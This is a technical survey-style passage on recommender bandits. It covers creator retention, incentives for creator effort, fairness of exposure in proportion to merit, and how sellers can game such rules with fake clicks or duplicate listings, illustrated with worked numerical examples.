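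Suppose there are two creators and two equally common types of user. Each type favours a different creator, getting a value of 1 from that creator and nothing from the other. To stay on the platform, Creator 1 needs 10 impressions in each phase of 100 rounds and Creator 2 needs 60. If every user sees their favourite, Creator 2 gets only about 50 impressions and soon leaves. Half the users then get nothing, and the average value per round falls to 0.5. If the platform instead shows Creator 2 to about ten of Creator 1's fans in each phase, Creator 2 stays. Those ten users get nothing but the other 90 see their favourite, so the average value per round is 0.9.

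The subsidy can also be a mistake. If only 10 users in 100 prefer Creator 2, the platform has to send 50 of Creator 1's fans to Creator 2 to reach the threshold. The average is then 0.5, compared with 0.9 if Creator 2 leaves. In examples of this kind, a subsidy raises the average only when the creator's own fans outnumber the fans sent from the other creator.

Creators who get enough exposure on average may still need protection from bad luck. If the two types are equally common and both creators need 40 impressions, each gets 50 in a typical phase. But one of them falls short in about 3.5% of phases, and a creator who falls short once leaves permanently. Over 200 phases, at least one creator is almost certain to leave unless the platform intervenes.

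None of this helps item B in the running example once the platform has established both click rates. Every user is more likely to click on A, so B has no fans whose later clicks could make up for those lost by showing it instead of A. The argument applies to specialists with an audience of their own, not to items that are slightly worse for everybody.

A platform that is still learning must also avoid losing creators before it can tell whether they are worth keeping. Ben-Porat and Torkan's algorithm starts with a trial period of roughly T^(2/3) rounds, in which every creator gets at least the threshold and a minimum number of trials. It then chooses which creators to keep, guarantees the threshold only to them and lets the others leave.

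For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. A trial that long leaves errors of about 1/√10,000, or one percentage point, in the estimated values. Over the remaining rounds, errors of that size add about 10,000 to the regret, on top of a similar amount from the trial itself. Regret therefore grows roughly as T^(2/3), and Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In a standard bandit, the best worst-case rate is √T, which would be only 1,000 here. Ben-Porat and Torkan measure regret against the best policy for a platform that already knows users' tastes, and that policy also subsidises creators when doing so is worthwhile.

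They also prove that two simpler approaches, never subsidising anyone and always keeping everyone, can have regret that grows in proportion to time. Their guarantee requires phases that are not too long, with enough impressions in each to meet all the thresholds and leave room for trials. The platform must also know the thresholds from the start, since without them every algorithm has regret in proportion to time on some problems. This is a demanding condition, because creators rarely say how many views would persuade them to stay.

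### When users leave as well

*Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds users who leave when their recommendations suit them badly. Its smallest example has two creators and six users. A creator stays only if they have at least three users, and a user stays only if their match score is at least 0.5. Two users score 1 with Creator 1 and 0 with Creator 2, and three users have the opposite scores. The sixth scores 0.5 with Creator 1 and 0.87 with Creator 2, so they would stay with either.

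In one example, two users like only Creator 1, while a third, flexible user prefers Creator 2 but would also accept Creator 1. A myopic policy, User-Centric, gives every user their favourite, so the flexible user goes to Creator 2. Creator 1 has only two users and leaves after the first round. Those two users then get Creator 2, whose content does nothing for them, and they leave after the second round. The Forward-Looking policy, which maximises long-run engagement, sends the flexible user to Creator 1, so everybody stays.

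| Total engagement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Centric | 5.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Forward-Looking | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Here the subsidy clearly pays. It costs 0.37 per round and saves two users worth 1 each.

Departures can also spread. In another example, Huttenlocher and colleagues place creators and users along a line of gradually changing tastes. Under User-Centric, one creator's departure drives out a neighbouring user, which leaves the next creator short of an audience, and so on until only two creators and two users remain. Forward-Looking keeps everyone, however long the line is. User-Centric can therefore end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible engagement, or with none in cases where every user leaves. Those cases assume that users quit if they get even one recommendation fewer than the standard number, which few real users would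 do.

Finding the Forward-Looking policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding a policy that guarantees any fixed fraction of its engagement is also NP-hard, although fast methods can do this if only creators can leave. When users can leave too, Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest serving the creators with the fewest potential fans first, which worked well in their simulations. The model assumes that the platform knows all tastes and thresholds and that nobody joins to replace those who leave, so it shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely one is.

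### What creators choose to make

Creators can also respond to low exposure with less effort. In *Learning and incentives in user-generated content*, Ghosh and Hummel (2013) study a bandit whose items come from people who choose whether to contribute and at what quality, defined as the probability that a viewer votes for the item. Contributors benefit each time the platform shows their work, but higher quality takes more effort. They all choose before the algorithm has learned anything.

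UCB can reward good work in this setting if the number of potential contributors grows slowly enough compared with the number of viewers. If it grows in proportion to the audience, UCB encourages very poor contributions, because trials use up most of the impressions. Contributors then get some exposure whatever the quality of their work, and few impressions remain to reward the best. Ghosh and Hummel propose running UCB on a random selection of about √T contributions, where T is the number of viewers, so a million viewers would mean about 1,000 contributions. Regret then grows more slowly than the number of viewers, even when measured against the highest quality anyone could have produced.

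Concentrated exposure is therefore part of what makes effort worthwhile. *Incentivizing High Quality User Contributions* (Liu and Ho, 2018) makes the same point with contributors who arrive one at a time, each with an item of fixed quality. If the platform can observe quality and shows only the best items, people post only when their item is good enough to stay near the top. If it shows items at random, the decision to post does not depend on quality.

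When quality has to be learned, the minimum exposure each new item receives, known as the Lai-Robbins floor, grows with the length of the run. Eventually, this exposure makes even worthless items worth posting, a problem Liu and Ho call the curse of exploration. In a run of a million rounds where the top item has a 5% click rate, textbook UCB would give an item that nobody ever clicks about 9,000 impressions. A hundred such items would take about three quarters of all impressions. Liu and Ho propose randomly discarding new contributions before anyone sees them, with a probability that rises over time. This discourages low-quality posts but also denies some good creators a trial.

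Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) study creators who keep producing and whose current work affects how often the platform recommends them later. They prove that under EXP3 and a related algorithm, Hedge, creators' effort approaches zero in the long run with the usual settings. Those settings make the algorithms' adjustments smaller over time, so good work brings less and less additional exposure. They also design algorithms that keep effort high.

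Creators may also try to attract clicks instead of satisfying users. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) model this with the example of Airbnb hosts, who can choose how clickable their listings are. Hosts want as many clicks as possible, while the platform also cares about what happens after the click. Algorithms that don't account for this strategic behaviour generally fail to achieve low regret.

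### Who pays for a newcomer's trial

Newcomers who never get a trial are another loss to future supply. Marko Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, explains why a labour market may try too few of them even if every employer acts sensibly. An employer can discover a newcomer's talent only by hiring them, and the result becomes public. If the newcomer turns out to be a star, rival employers bid up their pay, so the gain goes to the newcomer and not to the employer who took the risk. Newcomers usually cannot afford to pay for the trial in advance, so employers keep rehiring people who are only slightly better than an average newcomer. Fewer stars emerge, and those who do are very highly paid.

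The same reasoning applies to a front page. Suppose new songs have click rates spread evenly between 0% and 10%, one week on the page reveals a song's rate exactly, and a song can then stay for up to 15 more weeks. An untried song averages 5%, so keeping every song above 5% maximizes this week's clicks. In the long run, this gives new songs 12% of the slots and the page an average click rate of 7.2%. Dropping every song below 8% instead gives new songs 25% of the slots and raises the average to 8%. Replacing a song that gets 7% is worthwhile because the replacement might get 9% for the next 15 weeks.

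A platform that keeps its successful songs for the full 15 weeks has good reason to use the higher standard, but less if a singer can become known through the trial and then move to a rival. Terviö's argument therefore applies most strongly where creators can easily take their audience elsewhere. Long-term contracts would let whoever pays for the trial recover the cost, but would also tie creators to one platform.

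### What researchers have measured

The thresholds, permanent departures and chain reactions described above are all assumptions. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reviews models of how recommenders affect viewers and creators, and finds that the literature concentrates on predicting and controlling these effects, with much less work on monitoring them in practice. Researchers have measured a narrower set of effects, mainly that people produce more when they get more attention.

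A platform's ordinary records cannot establish whether low exposure makes creators post less. Creators with few views may be posting less because so few people watch, or they may have few views because they were never very committed. Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, point out that platforms do not assign attention at random, so users who receive a lot of it differ from the rest in other ways.

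The most direct evidence comes from *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023), which used two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok. To separate the effect of attention from differences between people, Srinivasan looked at posts that went viral largely by chance. Their producers posted more than twice as often for a month. In another experiment, Srinivasan used bots to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts, and this also led producers to post more.

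Both methods suggest that the first units of attention have the largest effect, so concentrating attention on a few creators may reduce total output. If a creator's output rose with the square root of attention, dividing one star's attention equally among four creators would yield twice the output the star produced alone. In Srinivasan's model, a platform may therefore gain by showing some low-quality content, because the attention encourages producers who also supply good content.

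This evidence covers gains in likes and comments, not losses of impressions. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) also studied the response to favourites, likes and retweets, using a large field experiment on Twitter. Creators whom nobody sees cannot receive any of these, so low exposure probably does reduce output. But the size of the response to a viral post is a poor guide to how many creators quit when they stop getting impressions.

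Tests that changed exposure directly provide limited evidence on retention. In the advertising test by Ye and colleagues, the ads that received help stayed active only slightly longer. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a system at Kwai, a short-video platform, that finds 200 suitable users for each new video. With 4 million uploads a day and about 100 million users, this requires about eight trial views per user per day. Kwai's engineers could measure the added exposure in each test, but creators' activity changes slowly, so a rise in active creators was difficult to detect in a single experiment. They measured it in a longer test of the combined changes. A short A/B test that finds no effect on creators is therefore weak evidence that low exposure does no harm.

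Concentration can also discourage people whose own exposure has not changed. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues hid a random selection of very popular creators from a tenth of a large video platform's users for eight days in January 2021. Those users watched 1.34% less than a control group but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their own videos were no more popular than before, so better exposure cannot explain the increase. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing very popular creators makes users think the competition is too tough to join.

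Stars can also help smaller creators. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Twitch, a live-streaming site, by Qian and Xie. When a star left, viewing fell in closely related categories, and smaller creators with similar content put in less effort. If a platform redistributes exposure so heavily that its stars leave, it could harm some of the creators it meant to help.

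## Giving exposure in proportion to merit

Better exploration can rescue an unlucky item, but it brings no lasting exposure to an item that is truly a little worse than the leader. A platform that wants to keep showing such an item needs a goal other than the largest number of clicks. Wang and colleagues propose that each item's exposure share should be proportional to its merit. The platform chooses a merit function f, which turns an item's click rate μ into a positive number, and the fair share of item a is

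π(a) = f(μₐ) / Σ f(μᵢ)

where the sum runs over all items. Only one set of shares satisfies this rule for any given merit function. Once the platform has chosen f, the click rates fix the whole division of exposure, and the platform has no freedom left to earn extra clicks.

### One constant settles most of the outcome

The simplest merit function is the click rate. Item A would then get 5/9 of the impressions (55.6%) and item B 4/9, and the platform would lose 8.9% of the clicks it could get by showing only A.

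In their tests, Wang and colleagues use f(μ) = exp(cμ), where the constant c controls how steeply merit rises with the click rate. A's share is then e^(0.01c) times B's. The table shows the result for a million impressions. Its last column replaces B with an item whose click rate is closer to A's.

| c | A's share | B's share | Expected clicks | Change from showing only A | B's share if its click rate were 4.9% |
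|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 45,250 | −9.5% | 49.8% |
| 100 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 47,311 | −5.4% | 47.5% |
| 300 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 49,526 | −0.9% | 42.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 50,000 | less than 0.01% | 26.9% |

At c = 10 the rule gives A and B nearly equal exposure, and at c = 1,000 it gives A almost all of it. The choice of c therefore matters more to B's seller than any detail of the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues leave that choice to the platform and give no method for making it.

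A suitable c also depends on what the platform counts. If it counts purchases, with rates of 0.5% for A and 0.4% for B, a c of 100 gives a split of 52.5 to 47.5 instead of 73 to 27. With f(μ) = μ the split would stay the same, because it then depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

### Two kinds of regret

Wang and colleagues score an algorithm in two ways. Fairness regret is the absolute difference between the probability that the algorithm picks an item and that item's fair share, summed over all items and rounds. Reward regret is the number of clicks the algorithm loses compared with a policy that gives every item exactly its fair share.

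When c = 100, an algorithm that always shows A has a fairness regret of 0.54 per round, because A gets 27 percentage points too much exposure and B gets 27 too little. Its reward regret over a million rounds is about −2,700, since it gets more clicks than the fair policy. Reward regret is measured against the fair policy, which already gets 5.4% fewer clicks than always showing A, so low reward regret doesn't mean that users lose little.

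Fairness regret depends on the selection probabilities in each round, not on the total exposure each seller receives. A fixed schedule that showed A 73 times and B 27 times in every hundred rounds would give both sellers the exposure the rule promises, yet its fairness regret would be 0.79 per round, worse than never showing B. The measure therefore suits algorithms that randomise and heavily penalises conventional UCB, which picks one item with certainty each round.

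### Fair versions of UCB and Thompson sampling

The fair UCB algorithm starts each round by putting an interval around every item's estimated click rate, extending w₀/√n on either side, where n is the item's number of impressions and w₀ is a constant. It then searches all combinations of click rates within these intervals for the one whose fair shares would bring the most clicks if those rates were correct. Finally, it draws an item at random according to those shares, shows it and records the response.

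Conventional UCB uses the highest plausible click rate for every item. The fair version may use the lowest for an item that is clearly worse, because lowering the merit assigned to that item gives better ones more exposure. This complicates the search, which Wang and colleagues solve only approximately.

Fair Thompson sampling avoids the search. It draws a plausible click rate for each item, converts the draws into fair shares, and picks an item at random using those shares as probabilities. If the draws are 5.2% for A and 4.4% for B, ordinary Thompson sampling shows A, while the fair version with c at 100 has a 69% chance of showing A.

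Sharing exposure also protects against lucky starts. Suppose A got 3 clicks from its first 100 impressions, and B's estimate is 4%. If the platform put these estimates directly into the formula with c = 100, A would still get 27% of the next impressions, and its estimate would soon recover. With c = 1,000, A would get about 45 of every million impressions, which is close to lock-in.

For K items and T rounds, the reward regret of both algorithms grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Their fairness regret grows no faster than

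L × √(KT) / γ

where L is the greatest steepness of the merit function and γ is the smallest merit an item can have. The guarantee for Thompson sampling is an average over problems with normally distributed responses, so it doesn't strictly cover clicks.

These bounds are informative only for long runs. With two items, a million rounds, c = 10 and click rates known to be below 10%, the full bound on fair UCB's fairness regret (at 95% confidence) is about 3.9 million, but the regret cannot exceed 2 million over that many rounds. For a rule that puts its current estimates into the formula, a rough calculation gives a fairness regret of about 3,300 at c = 10 and nearly ten times as much at c = 100.

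### When no algorithm can learn the fair shares

The bound becomes useless if γ approaches zero or L grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Their proof uses pairs of problems that look alike but require different shares of exposure.

When merits can be close to zero, an algorithm's fairness regret can grow in proportion to time. Suppose an item's merit is its expected response, and consider two problems with two items each. In the first, the expected responses are θ and 2θ, so the fair shares are one third and two thirds. In the second, both are 2θ, so each item should get half. If θ is as small as 1/√T, the random noise in T responses is about as large as the difference between the problems. An algorithm cannot tell which problem it faces, so it must behave in much the same way in both. It will therefore give the wrong shares in at least one, with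 a fairness regret of at least 0.015 × T.

Giving exposure in proportion to merit is difficult when sales are rare. If one product sells to one viewer in a million and another sells to two in a million, the second should get twice the exposure. But after a million impressions of each, the platform has perhaps one sale to compare with two.

A steep merit function causes the same problem at any level of merit. In the second proof, merit doubles from 1 to 2 as the expected response rises from 0 to 1/√T, which is 0.001 when T is a million rounds. Again, a difference too small to detect changes the ratio of fair shares from 1:1 to 2:1.

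The exponential function has this problem when c is large. At c = 1,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured click-rate gap between two nearly equal items changes each item's share of exposure by about 2.5 percentage points. With click rates near 5%, reducing the standard error of the gap to that size takes about 9.5 million impressions of each item.

### Results on the yeast and Yahoo! data

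In the yeast simulation, conventional algorithms eventually gave virtually all exposure to one of 14 labels, while both fair algorithms, tested with c = 4, converged to the fair shares. In another test, with c = 10, the fair algorithms' fairness regret grew at roughly the predicted rate, and their reward regret was far below the worst-case bound. Fair UCB had particularly low reward regret, partly because it deviated further from the fair shares than fair Thompson sampling did.

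A fair version of epsilon-greedy, which puts its estimates straight into the share formula, did surprisingly well for such a simple rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing items at random according to their fair shares already provides exploration. Their settings for fair UCB support this, since they leave little bonus for uncertainty. The theory calls for a w₀ of about 6 in a run of this size, but on the simulated data they tried only values of 0.1 or less.

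On click logs from Yahoo!'s Today Module, all three fair algorithms performed about equally well, even though click rates and the pool of articles changed over time. The test was easier than it sounds, because showing articles at random would have come fairly close to the fair shares. The average click rate was 3.6%, and with c set to 10, an article with a click rate of 6% would deserve only 1.27 times the exposure of an average one.

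### Rules that define fairness differently

Joseph and colleagues proposed an earlier rule in 2016 that forbids a platform from favouring a worse item over a better one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, study a strict version. It requires that, with high probability, one item has a better chance of selection than another only if its expected response is truly higher, for every kind of user and in every round.

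Their algorithms apply this by chaining together items whose estimates are too close to rank. Suppose four items have estimated click rates of 5.0%, 4.6%, 4.2% and 3.0%, and there is not yet enough data to rank items whose estimates are within half a percentage point of each other. The first item is too close to the second to rank, and the second is too close to the third, so all three get equal exposure and the fourth gets none. Dropping the third item as well would favour the second over it without evidence.

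Under this rule, A and B get equal exposure until the platform can tell them apart. If the platform accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error, that takes roughly 20,000 impressions of each, after which A gets all the exposure. The rule prevents a platform from favouring an item because of a lucky start, but it still permits a single winner with a small edge. Zhang and Wang show that when responses depend linearly on user characteristics, following the rule raises the best possible regret from the order of ln T to (ln T)².

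Calibrated fairness, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each item a share equal to the probability that its response would be the best. With clicks, most comparisons are ties because the user would click on neither item. A gets 50.5% if the platform splits ties evenly and 55.8% if it ignores them, the latter being close to its share when merit equals the click rate. Liu and colleagues proved a fairness regret of order T^(2/3) for their algorithm, and Wang and colleagues' method improves this to √T.

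Other researchers guarantee every item a minimum share of exposure. A 10% minimum for B loses 1,000 clicks in a million impressions, or 2%. The guarantee is easy to explain to sellers and suits creators who would leave if their exposure fell below a known level, but it ignores merit. Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026), in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, object that suitable quotas are hard to determine and become uninformative when there are many items. With 1,000 items, no common minimum can exceed 0.1%.

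The next table gives the long-run share of an item that competes with A alone.

| Rule | Rival at 4.9% | Rival at 4% | Rival at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never favour a worse item | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum share of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Calibrated fairness, ties split evenly | 49.95% | 49.5% | 48% |
| Merit equal to click rate | 49.5% | 44.4% | 16.7% |
| Merit exp(100μ) | 47.5% | 26.9% | 1.8% |

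Only the last rule gives a close rival almost half the exposure and a poor one almost none.

### What users give up

A drawback of sharing exposure is that users see items they like less. The loss is small when several albums are almost equally good, as in the case that prompted the proposal. With c at 100 and a rival at 4.9%, the platform loses about 475 of 50,000 clicks, or 1%. The loss grows when the rivals are clearly worse but still get a large share of exposure.

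It also depends on whether the rule applies to each user or to the whole audience. Wang and colleagues' personalised algorithms compute fair shares separately for each user. In the earlier example, songs A, B and C are the favourites of jazz, rock and folk fans respectively. If a song's merit for each group equals its click rate in that group, jazz fans hear song A 57% of the time and each of the other songs 21% of the time. The average click rate is then 5.2%, which is 26% lower than the 7.0% achieved when each group hears only its favourite.

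Personalisation alone had already given each song a third of the exposure. If the rule is instead applied to total exposure, using each song's click rate across all listeners, the fair shares are 35.9%, 33.3% and 30.8%. The service can reach them by playing folk fans song A instead of song C in only 2.6% of all impressions, which lowers the click rate by about 1%. The stricter rule gives each listener more variety, which Wang and colleagues also want for news feeds, but it sacrifices many clicks to be fair to songs.

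Fairness across the audience creates a practical problem, because the right choice for one user depends on what everyone else has seen. Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022), in *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure*, solve it with a method that adjusts each item's score as users arrive and then sorts the items as usual. Their objective is the average value to users minus a penalty for departing from proportional exposure, and the platform chooses how much fairness to enforce by setting the penalty's weight. They say the method adds almost no computing time, but this claim doesn't cover any loss of clicks. The method assumes that the platform already knows what each user likes.

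### Ranked lists

An item's exposure in a list depends on its position as well as on whether the algorithm selects it. *Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits* (Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof, 2022) studies algorithms built on the assumption that users read from the top and stop at the first item they like. These algorithms kept recommending a few items even though users mostly skipped them.

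Normally a click counts as 1 wherever the item appears in the list. The proposed remedy is to weight clicks by position, for example by log(1 + k) at position k, so that a click further down the list counts for more. This exposure-aware scheme can also subtract a penalty for items that users pass over.

Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof (2024), in *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation*, compared this with a conventional contextual bandit and with a baseline based on Wang and colleagues' rule. They simulated 50,000 rounds with 1,000 users from each of two rating datasets. The table shows results for lists of ten items. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of position-weighted exposure, so 1 means all items get the same exposure.

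| Method | MovieLens: lists with a click | MovieLens: equality | Yahoo! Music: lists with a click | Yahoo! Music: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 37.2% | 0.37 | 31.5% | 0.40 |
| Merit-based baseline | 35.7% | 0.42 | 30.9% | 0.46 |
| Exposure-aware, logarithmic weights | 36.1% | 0.51 | 30.7% | 0.52 |
| Exposure-aware, exponential weights | 37.2% | 0.43 | 31.7% | 0.55 |

Exposure became more equal while clicks fell by at most 3%, and with the exponential version they did not fall at all. In the MovieLens simulation, however, higher exploration settings lowered clicks without making exposure fairer in the long run.

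The reason for the improvement is less clear. Mansoury and colleagues want to reward clicks more at the bottom of the list and penalise missed clicks more at the top, but their formula uses the same weight for rewards and penalties, so no choice of weights can do both. The exponential weights decrease down the list, the opposite of what they intend for clicks. They also switched the penalty off in this comparison.

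Making exposure more equal did not make it proportional to merit either. Mansoury and colleagues divided each item's exposure by its merit, then measured how equal the results were. Perfectly proportional exposure would score 1, but the best score on MovieLens was 0.065, compared with 0.051 for the conventional algorithm. The merit-based baseline scored only 0.055, so it evidently did not make exposure proportional to merit as intended, and its results are weak evidence about Wang and colleagues' original algorithms.

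### Clicks as a measure of merit

A click rate may reflect a misleading headline, a good position or existing popularity. With Wang and colleagues' method, a platform can measure merit by other responses, such as finished songs or purchases. Suppose song A has a click rate of 5% and song B has 4%, but only 40% of the people who click on A finish it, compared with 60% for B. Then 2.0% of A's impressions lead to a finished play and 2.4% of B's do, so B has more merit by this measure.

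An imperfect measure of merit does less damage when exposure is proportional. If popularity inflated B's click rate from 4% to 5.1%, a system that maximises clicks would switch all exposure from A to B. With proportional exposure and c at 100, B's share would rise from 27% to 52%.

Sellers can exploit the same gradual response. If B's seller adds fake clicks on 1% of B's impressions, B's apparent click rate rises to 5% and its share of exposure to half. Under proportional exposure, every fake click gains a seller some exposure, whereas under winner-takes-all exposure, fake clicks help only if they make the item the leader.

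Zhang and Wang prove that manipulation can also defeat the rule against favouring worse items, without the platform losing clicks. Their attacker targets users who like two items equally. By distorting a few early responses, the attacker makes one item look worse, and the algorithm permanently stops showing it to those users. They like the other item just as much, so regret grows at the same rate, but the number of unfair rounds grows in proportion to time. The total distortion needed grows only as a power of ln T. The attacker knows the true response rates and sees each choice before altering the response, which most sellers could not do.

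As a defence, Zhang and Wang lengthen the initial trial and require stronger evidence before the algorithm favours an item. In the linear case, this adds regret in proportion to the total distortion C. The platform must know an upper limit on C in advance. It also cannot rely on click totals to detect such attacks, so it would have to audit exposure directly.

### Floods of weak items

The share formula gives every item some exposure, so many poor items can crowd out a good one. Suppose item A, with its 5% click rate, competes with items that all have a 1% click rate.

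| Number of weak items | A's share, c = 10 | Average click rate, c = 10 | A's share, c = 100 | Average click rate, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 1.5% | 85% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 35% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5% | 1.2% |

A steeper merit function partly solves this. For A to keep half the exposure against N weak items, c must be ln N / 0.04, which is 173 for a thousand items and 345 for a million. Even at c = 345, an item with a 4.9% click rate would get 41% of the exposure if it competed only with A. A platform can therefore exclude most weak items and still share exposure among the best.

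The formula takes the click rates as known. Showing each of a million new items just once would use a million impressions, and steeper functions need more accurate estimates. The platform could instead apply the formula only to a shortlist, but then whoever draws up the shortlist decides which items get no exposure.

### Splitting one item into many

The formula gives each item a share of exposure regardless of who sells it. If B's seller lists the same product several times, each copy has a click rate of 4% and receives a full share. With c at 100, the results over a million impressions are as follows.

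| Listings of B | Share of each listing | Seller's total share | A's share | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 47,311 |
| 2 | 21.2% | 42.4% | 57.6% | 45,761 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44,754 |
| 10 | 7.9% | 78.6% | 21.4% | 42,137 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 40,265 |

The seller of the worse product needs only three listings to overtake A. Fairness regret stays at zero throughout, because every listing gets exactly its fair share.

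Copies also help sellers under conventional bandits, because these algorithms must try each new listing. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, show that copying can make a standard algorithm's regret grow in proportion to time. Their hierarchical version of UCB removes the incentive to copy and keeps regret to the order of ln T. For a fixed number of copies, though, a conventional bandit eventually stops showing the worse product, while the proportional rule gives the seller extra exposure for as long as the copies are listed.

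Sharma and colleagues define merit in a way that partly solves the problem. They measure an item's merit by how much it adds to a set of items on average, over all sets of the permitted size and all orders in which the items could join. This is a version of the Shapley value, a standard method of dividing credit in cooperative games.

Suppose a page has two slots, and songs X, Y and Z draw clicks from 6%, 4% and 4% of visitors, with no overlap between their audiences. X deserves 6/14 of the exposure, or 43%. If its label uploads an identical copy and the platform judges each song alone, the two copies get 12/20, or 60%. By Sharma and colleagues' measure, a copy adds 6 points beside Y or Z but only 3 on average beside the other copy, so its merit falls from 6 to 5. The two copies then get 10/18, or 56%. Copying still increases the song's exposure because the page has only two slots and the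 copies rarely appear together.

Their algorithm learns these merits from only the total response to each set. Its fairness regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), and they prove that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly. In a simulation on a Facebook network of 534 people, after 100 million rounds, it chose people to spread a message almost exactly in proportion to their merit. Recommenders can usually record which item a user clicked, so this harder problem arises mainly when they measure a response to the whole page, such as time spent.

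A platform could also apply the share formula twice, first to divide exposure among sellers and then to divide each seller's share among their listings. If a seller's merit is the merit of their best item, B's seller gets 27% however many copies they list. But a label with a thousand different songs then gets no more exposure than a singer whose only song is as good as the label's best, and a seller who opens ten accounts still gets ten shares.
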